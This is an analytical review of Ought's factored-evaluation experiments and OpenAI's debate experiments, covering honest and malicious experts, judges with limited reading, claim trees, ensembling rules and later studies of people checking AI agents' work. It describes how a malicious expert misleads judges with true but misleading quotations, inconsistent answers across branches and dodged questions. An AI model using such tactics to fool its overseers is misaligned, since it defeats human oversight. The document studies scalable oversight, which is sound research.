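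This is a good defence of Ought's ambitions, but it fits the 2018 experiments less well, because SAT questions are far from the hardest case. Ought's aim at that stage was to get "simple" problems solved reliably, and it had not managed this by the end of the year. A better excuse for those failures is that the groups had little time and practice.

Wentworth's examples are good evidence that splitting a task adds a lot of work. Distillation lets amplification handle a lot of extra work, but amplification can't handle an important question that no number of people can split. Wentworth believes that such questions are common, and that amplification needs the large majority of real problems to be splittable. Neither the reading sessions nor Relay came close to settling whether Wentworth is right, since a group that runs out of time looks the same whether its task can't be split or just needs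 more time.

### The same design with language models

In 2019, Ought began using models instead of people to split up questions. It trained GPT-2 to do this for questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system looked up the subquestions on Google, combined the results and answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly. A second project used estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, which a person might split into the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones only 15 per cent of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach was promising.

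Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that answers a scientific question by suggesting subquestions, finding papers on them, answering from each abstract and summarising the answers. Stuhlmüller described it as the natural continuation of the work with human participants.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to the original design. A model receives a problem and either classifies it as simple enough for one worker or splits it among several. It can give every worker the same task on a different portion of the data, or give the workers different steps. It is instructed to include everything a worker needs in the subproblem's description, because the worker will see neither the original problem nor the other parts.

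This kind of isolation is easier with models, because each call can start from only the question and the experimenter doesn't have to find a new person for every node. However, a model's answers can also draw on a great deal of knowledge from training. If the novel was in the training data, the model may mention the cut brakes as readily as the assistant who had read the book, and the experimenter will again mistake a bad split for a good one. A careful test would need material that the model was not trained on.

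*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) measures the benefit of splitting up the work in a system that operates a phone. One agent plans, another decides what to do next and a third carries it out, each with only the context it needs. On one set of tasks, removing the split and changing nothing else lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 36. Splitting brought no significant gain on short, single-screen tasks. If people are similar, a five-minute reading question was a poor test of the benefits of decomposition. But the phone system's designers chose its division of labour in advance, whereas Ought's participants had to find their own for every question.

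## Judges choosing between experts who know the whole tree

When Ought switched to factored evaluation, it gave two experts the whole text and had each propose an answer. Judges who had not read the text then chose between the answers. This differed from factored generation, in which no participant knew very much.

### The rules of the contest

The protocol in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) uses album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The root question is what the reviewer thinks of the album, and the rules are:

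- The judge can read at most 650 characters, roughly 110 words, and so never sees the whole review.
- Two experts can read all of it, and each gives the judge an answer. One is honest. The other is malicious and tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible.
- The judge can ask the experts up to six questions before choosing.
- Nobody can lie about the wording of a quotation or its position in the review.
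- Every question starts the same contest again. Both experts answer it, and a different judge chooses between their answers, after asking further questions if necessary.
- A branch ends when a judge chooses without asking anything.

When experts disagree about the review, the rule about quotations gives the judge, who can't look anything up, something to rely on besides the experts' word. But an expert can still quote a real sentence that gives a false impression, and a skilled malicious expert will do so often.

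Stuhlmüller described the experts' instructions in a talk in June 2019, when the texts were Wikipedia articles. Ought told the honest expert to read the article and "try to be as accurate and honest as possible". The malicious expert won if the judge accepted an answer that seemed plausible but was clearly wrong to anyone who had read the entire article. This condition ensures there is a right answer. It also rules out slight exaggerations and arguable readings, which a system trained for approval might well produce, so the contest is probably easier for judges than real training would be. Only the malicious expert had a reward at stake. When asked about this, Stuhlmüller said that rewarding the honest expert was the right approach in the long run, but that for now Ought relied on people doing the right thing.

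The reading sessions of late 2018 took about 50 hours of participants' time in total (Ought, 2018). By October 2019, the experiments had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. Ought had advertised for contractors at $25 an hour and wanted them to stay for at least a few months, because playing well took practice. They took turns online, so they didn't have to work at the same time.

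### One question followed down two levels

Suppose a reviewer calls an album "the most confident record they have made" and then adds, "Confidence was never what they lacked." She goes on to praise the singing, but complains that the songs are weak. One path through a contest about this invented review might look like this:

| Level | Question | Honest expert | Malicious expert |
|---|---|---|---|
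| Root | What does the reviewer think of the album? | She is disappointed by it. | She is impressed, and calls it "the most confident record they have made". |
| One level down | Does she mean the line about confidence as praise? | No, her next sentence takes the compliment back. | Yes, and she praises the singing too. |
| Two levels down | What is the sentence after the line about confidence? | "Confidence was never what they lacked." | She goes on to say good things about the singer. |

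The judge at the bottom can choose immediately. The malicious expert can't invent a sentence or lie about where one appears, so it has to dodge the question, while the honest expert quotes the review. The middle judge receives the honest answer, sees that the compliment was not sincere, and also picks the honest expert. The root judge then knows that the main evidence for "impressed" wasn't praise, and picks "disappointed". None of the three judges has read more than a few lines of the review.

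This worked because the root judge asked a good question. If the judge had asked whether the reviewer calls the album confident, both experts could truthfully have said yes, and the wrong answer would have looked better than before. True subanswers can mislead a judge who asks the wrong question, so the experiment tests both how well people split up an evaluation and whether they can spot a lie.

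Stuhlmüller demonstrated a longer path with the article on Project Habakkuk, the plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp. One expert answered that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge asked for the best argument for one answer over the other, which was that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat from the same material. The judge then asked how strong that argument was. Further down, a judge had to decide whether the programme's makers had doubted that the idea would work at full scale. Both experts quoted the article. One chose a passage about the material being bulletproof, which did not answer the question. The other chose a passage about how the makers had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier.

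### What the experts are for

In the reinforcement-learning variant, copies of the model help the judge, and training also rewards the model for its answers to subquestions, as Saunders described. By the end of training, the model should be able to answer every question in the tree. An experimenter without such a model needs a person who can already do this. Someone who has read a review can answer nearly any question about it, and so can stand in for the trained model.

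The two experts' answers represent two samples from the model, one that training should encourage and one that it should discourage. If judges pick the honest answer at every node, whatever the malicious expert tries, then rewarding their choices would teach the model to answer honestly throughout the tree. If judges choose a false subanswer and it changes the verdict at the root, the model could learn to give such answers in training. The design assumes that the model sometimes proposes the honest answer. Early in training both samples might be wrong, and the experiment doesn't test that case because one expert is always honest.

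Stuhlmüller used the decision whether to have laser eye surgery to explain how good incentives for small questions could lead to good incentives for large ones. One expert says no, because the risks outweigh the benefits, and another says yes, because the operation will pay for itself over ten years. The patient can't tell which answer is better, but can read ten Reddit posts and tell which of two lists matches the factors they discuss. If experts expect to be caught if they lie about such lists, the patient can trust the lists and use them to judge a slightly harder question, and so on up to the original one.

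Experts also save the experimenter from building most of the tree. In factored generation, people lower in the tree would have to find and report on the relevant passages to answer a question about the reviewer's opinion of the singing. An expert can answer it in one sentence, but somebody has to check the expert's answers. In factored evaluation, the opposing expert does this by offering a different answer.

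Finally, experts know where the argument for a wrong answer fails. In the example, the case for "impressed" fails at one sentence, which a judge limited to 650 characters would probably never find without help. The honest expert can point to that sentence, but the malicious expert also knows about it and will try to keep the judge away from it or look for another question that a judge is likely to get wrong.

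### Five questions in place of 121

Suppose that every judge above the bottom of a tree asks three questions, and the tree has four levels below the root. The number of questions in it is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

A single path from the root to the bottom has only five. With b subquestions to each question and d levels below the root, the general formulas are

whole tree: (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

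one path: d + 1

If judges used all six questions they are allowed, a tree of the same depth would have 1,555 questions, but each path would still have five.

Each contest takes at least two answers and a verdict, so the whole tree of 121 questions needs at least 363 pieces of work, while the path needs 15. The saving is slightly smaller in practice, because the four judges above the bottom of the path also ask a total of eight questions that lead away from it. The experts have to settle on answers to these, but no judge has to choose between competing answers.

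One path can stand in for the whole tree because a wrong answer at the root can always be traced to a mistake by a particular judge. Suppose the root judge picks the wrong answer. If all the subanswers this judge received were right, the mistake happened at the root. Otherwise at least one subanswer was wrong, and the experimenter can move down to the judge who chose it and check that judge's subanswers in the same way. The tree is finite, so this search must end at a judge who chose wrongly either despite having only right subanswers or without asking anything. A single path connects that judge to the root. An experimenter who doesn't know the path might have to run the whole tree to find it, but an expert who knows the tree can go straight to that judge.

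Saunders, who joined Ought in May 2019, said the reinforcement-learning variant is easier to test with people because of the size of the trees and the availability of experts who know the whole tree.

### What the experts have to be like

The shortcut relies on the experts knowing the same things and answering consistently, and on the malicious one trying hard to win.

When both experts know the whole tree, the contest resembles training, in which both answers come from the same model. This is easy to arrange for a short review, since both experts can read all of it. If the honest expert only skims the review and misses the sentence that takes back the compliment, the answer "impressed" may win. The experimenter may then blame the judge, or decomposition itself, for an error caused by careless reading. If the malicious expert reads carelessly, the lies will be weak and the method will look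 better than it is.

Stuhlmüller hoped to run the next experiments with experts who had read a whole book, could search with Google or knew physics. Equal knowledge would be harder to arrange there, because two physicists have studied different things and two people with a search engine will find different pages. Even experts with identical knowledge may both miss the flaw in a long argument, as happened in later experiments on debate.

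Consistency matters because the judges work separately, so a malicious expert could tell each of them something different. In one branch, the expert might say that the reviewer is sincere throughout, so her line about confidence is praise. In another, when a judge asks about her complaint that the songs are weak, the same expert might say that she is joking. Each claim might convince its judge, and if the branches meet only near the root, perhaps nobody will compare the two. Following a single path doesn't solve this, because the conflicting claim may be in a branch that nobody explores.

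Honest experts can also be inconsistent. If several people take turns in the role, one might read the review as disappointed and another as mixed. A judge who notices the difference could reasonably take it as a sign of lying and choose the malicious expert.

The requirement that the malicious expert try hard is the most difficult to meet. Shah discussed it in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment. Ought wanted a set-up in which the judge reliably picks the honest answer however powerful the malicious expert is. That would have to hold against every possible malicious strategy, and people may not find the best ones. To compensate, Ought gave the malicious expert many advantages over the honest expert. Its participants still weren't always ruthless, and Ought thanked them for hiding jokes in their malicious answers, which a system trained only to win would have no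 reason to do.

Because Ought gives the malicious expert an advantage, judges who still pick the honest answer provide stronger evidence for the method than they would in an even contest. But if they pick the wrong one, the cause could be the judges, their questions or the honest expert's handicap. Ought's choice makes sense if the worst outcome is to trust a method that doesn't work, but an experimenter who wants to learn from failures would have to run some even contests too.

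### Knowledge that would spoil the supervised test

Factored generation, the experiment for the supervised variant, can't use experts who know the whole tree, because their knowledge can make up for a bad split. For example, the assistant who had read the novel about the car crash made up for one by mentioning the cut brakes.

In factored evaluation, the honest expert can mention the brakes, but the malicious expert has read the same book and can reply with an equally detailed story about a patch of ice. The judge can't tell which story is true from how much each expert seems to know, and still has to find a question that distinguishes the two stories, such as what the mechanic found when he examined the car.

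Factored generation therefore requires keeping outside knowledge from everyone in the tree, while factored evaluation requires keeping it only from the judges. A judge who had already read the review would spoil the evaluation test, just as the well-read assistant spoiled the generation test.

Success with experts would be evidence that people can supervise somebody who knows the answer, but not that they could have reached the answer by splitting up the work themselves. This is acceptable for the reinforcement-learning variant, because the model proposes the answers. In the supervised variant the amplified person has to produce them, so the experiment would not test the most important step.

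### Christiano's case for the experiments

Christiano argued in 2019 that Ought's experiments were among the most promising work on AI alignment. He wasn't neutral, since he donated to Ought and sat on its board. He reasoned that training makes a system pursue a measurable objective, so in the best case the system behaves like an expert whose pay depends on that objective. The people training it are like an employer who can't tell good work from bad, and they need an objective that gives the expert a reason to reveal what it knows. Ought described its problem similarly, as making untrusted experts as helpful as experts who sincerely want to help.

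Christiano thought human experts were a useful analogy for powerful AI, and that researchers should use it as much as they could. Factored evaluation was also a large part of his best guess about how to align AI systems, which might literally involve training them to replace the people in Ought's experiments. He wanted the experiments to be working well at scale before AI was powerful enough to take part, so that researchers could revise or reject the scheme while there was still room for error. But Ought stopped the human experiments before they worked reliably, and language models can now play both the experts and the judge.

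Christiano thought the experiments would be worthwhile even if factored evaluation did not matter for AI alignment. It is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps people get what they actually want. He was more confident that this was a real problem than that the current understanding of AI alignment was correct.

A reader asked whether economists and others who study institutions had already worked on this. Christiano replied that there is a large literature on how to pay people whose work is hard to monitor, but it usually assumes that the employer can find out the truth or see how a decision turned out, at least in part or at some cost. He knew of no work in economics on the case with no outside source of truth, apart from negative results that economists use to justify making other assumptions. In his view, working institutions always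 have at least one of the following:

- experts they trust, or a person in charge who understands the area
- a trusted person who can follow an expert's reasoning once somebody explains it
- a way to monitor outcomes and see what works in the end

Christiano didn't know of any institution that does well when it has none of the three. Ought's experiments don't quite recreate that situation, because the experimenter can read the review and check who was right, which is necessary for scoring the judges. A bigger difference is that a judge in these experiments lacks only facts, and could answer the root question after a few minutes with the review. Christiano acknowledged that the reading limit was artificial and called it a warm-up for cases where nobody could explain the experts' knowledge to one judge in a reasonable time. Even complete success with reviews wouldn't show that the method works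 when a judge would first have to learn some physics. Failure with reviews would be more informative, unless it resulted from careless play or unfinished trees.

### The results, and the strategies participants tried

Stuhlmüller said in June 2019 that it had taken about six months to reach this set-up. He hoped to have relatively conclusive evidence for limited sets of questions over the next year or so. In October, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for reading comprehension. To meet that standard, the judge had to choose the honest answer consistently, even when the malicious expert was very strong or had many advantages. Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of the year.

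Some malicious experts won because a participant misread a question or the text, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and let them vote, which it called ensembling. Other contests never finished. One tree with 42 subquestions still had no answer at the root after more than two months, although 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments.

Ought called this an extreme example, but a tree can easily grow that large under its rules. If the root judge asks six questions, and the judges of those questions ask six each, there are 42 subquestions after two levels. At the pace of the unfinished tree, asking all the questions in a tree of 121 would take nearly six months. The judges also seem to have been less isolated than the rules imply. With 43 questions including the root, and only 22 people to fill every role, some people probably judged more than one question about the same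 text. By their second or third question, they would have known more about the text than they could learn from 650 characters.

To make sure that trees finished, Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on one path to explore and yield to each other's answers on the rest of the tree. Shah noted that this makes the experiment similar to debate. The method works best when a wrong answer depends on a single lie. If the malicious expert lies in two branches and the honest expert can contest only one, the judge will receive the other lie unopposed. If the malicious expert instead has to yield everywhere outside the chosen path, the experiment will fail to identify judges who would be fooled by two lies together but not by either one alone.

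Ought had also expected participants to discover good strategies for questioning the experts once they knew the rules and got feedback on their play. They did develop some interesting tactics, but many of these worked only for the specific rules or for Pitchfork reviews, while Ought wanted strategies that would carry over to open-ended questions. Its own staff found the task difficult too. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies in a concentrated way, and that a background in probability and logic helped. Four of the attempts were:

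- *Claim Validation*, by Erol Can Akbaba. The judge splits each answer into separate claims. The experts provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- *Malicious Credences*, by Liam Donovan. The experts state how probable it is that each answer is the better one and which parts are likely to mislead. They also provide the evidence that should most help the judge to update.
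- *What procedure should I use?*, by Christiano and Saunders. The judge always asks the experts how to decide between the two answers, and then follows the procedure.
- *Factored Justification*, by Saunders, and the similar *Factored Explanation*, by Mati Roy. The experts write out a complete argument for each answer in advance, in a standard format with claims arranged in levels, and the judges check the two arguments.

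Ought did not think any of these was sufficient alone. In the album example, Claim Validation would separate the singing from the songs, which makes it harder to pass off praise for one as praise for the other, but the judge would still have to notice that the line about confidence was not a compliment. Malicious Credences involves asking a liar which parts of an answer are misleading, so it can help only if something discourages the liar from lying about that too. Asking for a procedure uses the experts' knowledge well, since the honest expert can say exactly where to look. However, the malicious expert will propose a procedure that favours the wrong answer, and choosing between procedures may be no easier than choosing between answers.

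These difficulties matter for training as well as for experiments, because the judge's questions help determine the reward. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah took them as a sign that the people who supervise AI need training in giving the right kind of feedback, but thought the experiments were still too exploratory for big conclusions. Ought decided that its staff would design the strategies and test them in smaller steps, starting with one-layer trees. It also recruited ten academics to review its experiments.

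Factored Justification suits this approach best because an expert who has to write the whole argument in advance can't tell different judges different things or keep adding branches until the tree is too large to finish. The next experiment, which Ought (2020) reported in January, used short trees of claims that participants could check one step at a time.

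## Checking an argument one step at a time

In the experiment Ought published in January 2020, judges checked single steps of an argument without seeing the source text or the rest of the argument. A fixed rule combined their separate answers into a verdict, whereas in a debate a judge would choose the winner.

### Two experts and a film review

The texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert. One expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and this opinion counted as the right answer. The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step but could only add quotations, not explain what was wrong.

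Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters (about 35 words) of supporting quotations and another 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, subclaims came between the claim and the quotations, so there were two kinds of step. Some judges saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Judges at the root didn't have to consider whether the subclaims had good support, because other judges were checking that.

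### From judgments to a verdict

At least four people judged each step, giving a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. Instead of taking a vote, Ought ensembled their answers with a rule that has two adjustable settings:

- The percentile determines which judgment represents the group. The 50th percentile is the middle judgment, and a low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.
- The threshold is the score a step must exceed to count as valid.

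A weakest-link rule classifies the root claim as true if every step in the argument is valid, and as false if any step fails.

Suppose an expert claims that a reviewer found a film too long. The two subclaims are that the middle hour bored her and that she would have cut a subplot. Four people judge each of the three steps:

| Step | Judgments (%) | 25th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
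| Root claim, given both subclaims | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | 60.3 |
| She was bored, given the quotations | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 70 | 55.6 |
| She would have cut the subplot, given the quotations | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 45 | 30.6 |

With four judgments, the 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest to the second lowest. For the last step, that is 30 + 0.75 × 20 = 45. If the threshold is 50, this step fails and the rule classifies the claim as false, although the other two steps pass comfortably. With a plain average, the last step would score 60 and the claim would pass.

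The 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment. With this percentile and a threshold of 29, the weakest step scores 30.6 and the claim passes. If a fifth judge gave that step 20 per cent, its score would drop to 20.4 and the claim would fail. In this example, the verdict depends as much on the choice of percentile and threshold as on the judgments.

### What the judges achieved

The experts produced 51 trees, each about a different review. Ought analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. In these, 24 root claims were true and 25 were false. The dataset had 2,722 judgments. Of these, 1,552 were at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

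Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the rule accepts. Ought cared most about precision, because it considered accepting a false claim the worse mistake. For each depth, it looked for the settings with the highest recall among those with precision above 80 per cent:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
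|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold (%) | 59 | 69 | 23 |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, not 49, so they apparently include the two trees that the analysis was meant to leave out. This makes little difference to the percentages, but the columns don't cover exactly the same trees.

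A bigger problem is that Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, as it acknowledged. It had picked a threshold beforehand but decided that the set-up had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. Fitting settings to the data can make uninformed judgments look informative, as the results at depth 0 show. Judges there saw only the claim and could not tell whether it was true. Their median answer was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51 trees. The fitted settings still gave perfect precision and 55 per cent accuracy, compared with the 51 per cent accuracy of rejecting every claim.

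The accuracy at depth 2 is 34 correct verdicts out of 49. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.69 ± 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 49) ≈ 0.69 ± 0.13

or about 56 to 82 per cent. This makes no allowance for the fitting, so the real uncertainty is greater. The interval also includes the 65 per cent from depth 1, and some judges at depth 2 saw more text. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that splitting an argument further made the verdicts more accurate.

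Other settings gave worse results at depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold (%) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 67% |
| 25 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 59% |
| 50 | 75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 55% |

The best settings come close to giving every judge a veto. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and a single judgment below 23 per cent was usually enough to reject the claim. This probably worked because most judges were too trusting. The average judgment was above 50 per cent for most steps, even where the expert thought the claim was false, so averaging would have hidden the low judgments of the few people who noticed a problem. But the rule becomes stricter as more people judge a step, and Ought did not keep that number constant, so the same argument could pass with four judges and fail with ten.

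A strict rule also rejects some false claims for the wrong reason. If a judge objects to a sound step in the argument for a false claim, the verdict still counts as correct. The fitted rule rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones, so it would have rejected many of the false claims even if it couldn't tell true from false. Its acceptances are better evidence that it could, since it accepted ten true claims and only one false one. If those 11 claims had been drawn at random from the 49, a split at least this favourable would occur less than once in 500 tries. Choosing the settings afterwards weakens this evidence, but probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ought also found a difference when it scored steps by their 25th percentile. Nine trees with false root claims had a step below 25 per cent, but only one tree with a true root claim did.

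Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that it was brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step. That seems fair, although the result may not apply to other arguments. Ought's employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited trees of depth 2. Many participants judged several steps of one tree, although Ought discarded judgments from people who reported that this had affected them. In a comment on Evans's announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-up, but nobody answered.

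### Evidence that is missing or spread out

To find out why verdicts were wrong, Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50. It counted nine false claims that the rule accepted, though its published precision and accuracy at these settings imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. Eight had steps that were too complex, and most of the nine had both problems.

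One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The argument didn't connect the excitement to the politics, and the second expert couldn't point this out because no sentence in the review states that the excitement wasn't about the politics.

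In other cases, the answer was spread across the review. An expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. This is clear from the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long, but is hard to show in a 200-character rebuttal. The limit also hurt true claims. For six of the 12 true claims that the rule rejected, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may make it clear that a film is good by describing many scenes with affection, without ever saying so.

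Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims, with quotations to support them and further rebuttals in reply. The expert could then have said that the evidence about politics was missing. This would also have made the trees larger. Ought did not test the proposal.

More recent studies suggest that people overlook missing evidence even when they can see all the steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a web browser. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. They also needed to know what the agent had searched for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps tends to leave out. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but it did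 not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their final verdicts, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people checking the work of AI agents. They tested the code and looked at its results, but none of their checks could have revealed a hidden defect, and they believed they had checked enough.

Splitting a problem into subtasks sometimes leaves out the important question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide questions into subtasks and send people the ones it was unsure about. This did not improve results on three deception-detection tests. When given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model created subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was deceiving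 anyone. Accuracy on difficult reading questions rose by 25 percentage points, but this is weak evidence for human checking, because people received only 0.5 per cent of those subtasks.

It is easier to simplify a task than to supply missing evidence, and Ought suggested starting with something simpler than film reviews, such as arithmetic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues had 125 university students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine in ten solutions contained a deliberate error. Students who read plain text found the faulty step 66 per cent of the time, while those who saw the steps as an interactive diagram found it 85 per cent of the time. The layout evidently matters, but students reading plain text still missed about a third of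 the errors, even though they could see the whole solution and the mathematics was far below their level. Students were also too trusting, since calling every solution wrong would have been right 90 per cent of the time, more often than the average in any group.

### When the experts are wrong

Of the 12 true claims that the rule rejected, eight involved substantial mistakes by the experts who built the argument. Some experts wrote vague claims, chose poor quotations or made a subclaim more specific than the review allowed. The judges may have been right to reject these arguments, since a judge should reject a bad step even when the root claim is true. But the experiment counts these rejections as errors because it scores verdicts against the truth of the root claim.

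In other cases, the right answer was doubtful. Ought found that the truth of five of the 12 rejected true root claims was ambiguous, and that three of the accepted false claims were not necessarily false. The entry rule allowed for some of this. If experts are 90 per cent sure of every claim and their confidence is accurate, about five of the 49 claims will be labelled wrongly. Judges who reached the truth 74 per cent of the time would then appear to be right only 69 per cent of the time, assuming that their errors are unrelated to the labelling errors.

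Such errors are common in larger datasets too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 datasets used to test automated fact-checkers, and found that 6.7 per cent had the wrong label and another 9.1 per cent were ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved one fact-checker from second place to fifth. People also find it hard to agree on where an argument goes wrong. For *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators looked for the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. The first three annotators all agreed on 80 to 96 per cent of the correct solutions, depending on the difficulty of the problems, but on only 48 to 67 per cent of the faulty ones.

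Ought suggested having several people check each root claim before anyone builds a tree on it. This takes less work than collecting more than 30 judgments on an argument for a claim that may turn out to be ambiguous. Having someone who has read the whole review assess each step would also help experimenters tell a judge's mistake from an expert's.

### How small errors add up

Even with perfect experts and good judges, the weakest-link rule will reject many sound arguments. Suppose an argument has five sound steps, and each passes 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole argument passes

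0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of the time. To accept 95 per cent of such arguments, each step would need to pass about 99 per cent of the time.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, derive a similar product for a person who checks a language model's claim through a series of small tests. In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for clashes by testing randomly chosen requirements. Every extra test is another chance to find a clash, so a longer review also makes it harder for a bad schedule to pass. In a claim tree, however, the flaw may be in a single step, and only the people who judge that step can find it. The other steps give a sound argument more chances to be rejected, but they don't give anyone another chance to find the flaw in a bad one.

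Zhang and colleagues also work out when several small checks are better than one large one. The small checks have to be much easier, because a true claim must pass all of them and the person has less time for each. In their matrix multiplication example, five small checks meet the targets for both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, while one full check narrowly misses the target for accepting false claims. But this result depends on their assumptions about how difficult each check would be for a person. If the full check were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too.

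Ought eventually wanted to use trees of depth 5, which it hoped would give reliable verdicts on a wider range of claims, but a sound argument is much less likely to pass in a tree that large. If every claim has three subclaims, the tree has 121 steps. If each step passes 95 per cent of the time, a sound argument would pass about once in 500 attempts. Even at 99 per cent per step, it would pass only about 30 per cent of the time.

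Ensembling can solve this problem if judges make independent mistakes. If five people judge each step and the majority decides, a sound step passes 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 95, and the whole tree of 121 steps passes about 87 per cent of the time. This takes 605 judgments. Letting any one judge veto a step has the opposite effect. If each of seven judges has a 5 per cent chance of vetoing a sound step, a four-step argument passes only 24 per cent of the time. The near-veto that suited Ought's data would therefore be a poor choice for larger trees.

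Majority voting helps in practice, though less than this calculation suggests. Xu and colleagues found that people answering whole questions alone were right 43.5 per cent of the time, while the majority answer was right 49.9 per cent. Voting raised accuracy from 51.5 to 61.1 per cent on difficult reading questions, but slightly lowered it on a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that most people share. If a misleading quotation leaves each judge with a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 32 per cent of the time. Ought's judges disagreed widely, which voting could correct, but they also tended to overlook the same missing evidence.

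Errors at different steps can also be linked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some subtasks will still require judgments on which experts disagree, and that shared uncertainty makes the answers hard to combine into an overall assessment. If the judges of three subclaims all miss the same irony, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. But linked errors do less damage to sound arguments than independent errors do, because they are concentrated in fewer arguments.

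A rule could also treat doubt differently from disagreement. A judge who answers 50 per cent may think the evidence is evenly balanced, or may have no idea, and the weakest-link rule can reject the argument in either case. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided rumours into subclaims and had a language model give the final verdict. Marking a subclaim as unverified harmed the verdict less than confidently mislabelling it. Dividing the rumours helped only when each subclaim came with its own evidence, which people had selected after reading the relevant articles. Ought's judges also received evidence for their own step, but it came from experts arguing for or against the claim.

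Another way to limit compounding is to judge only one path through the tree. A sound argument would then have to pass five steps instead of 121, and would be accepted 77 per cent of the time even with one judge per step. However, an expert would have to choose a path that exposes the flaw in an unsound argument.

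## Debate between experts along one path of the tree

In a debate, the experts choose which path of the tree to follow, and a judge decides who won. A team at OpenAI ran such debates in 2019 and 2020 to test whether people who understood physics could lead a judge who didn't to the flaw in a wrong answer. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, covers the second half of 2019, when malicious experts kept finding ways to avoid being caught and the team repeatedly rewrote the rules.

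The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space the cube took up below the surface. As in Ought's experiments, one expert was honest and the other malicious.

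### Debates in free text

At first there were few rules. The experts took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, about 60 words. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was workers' accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right answer or a wrong one. The harder baseline is an early form of consultancy, in which the judge hears only one expert.

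The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. It then tried very smart, motivated judges, who could talk to the experts and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

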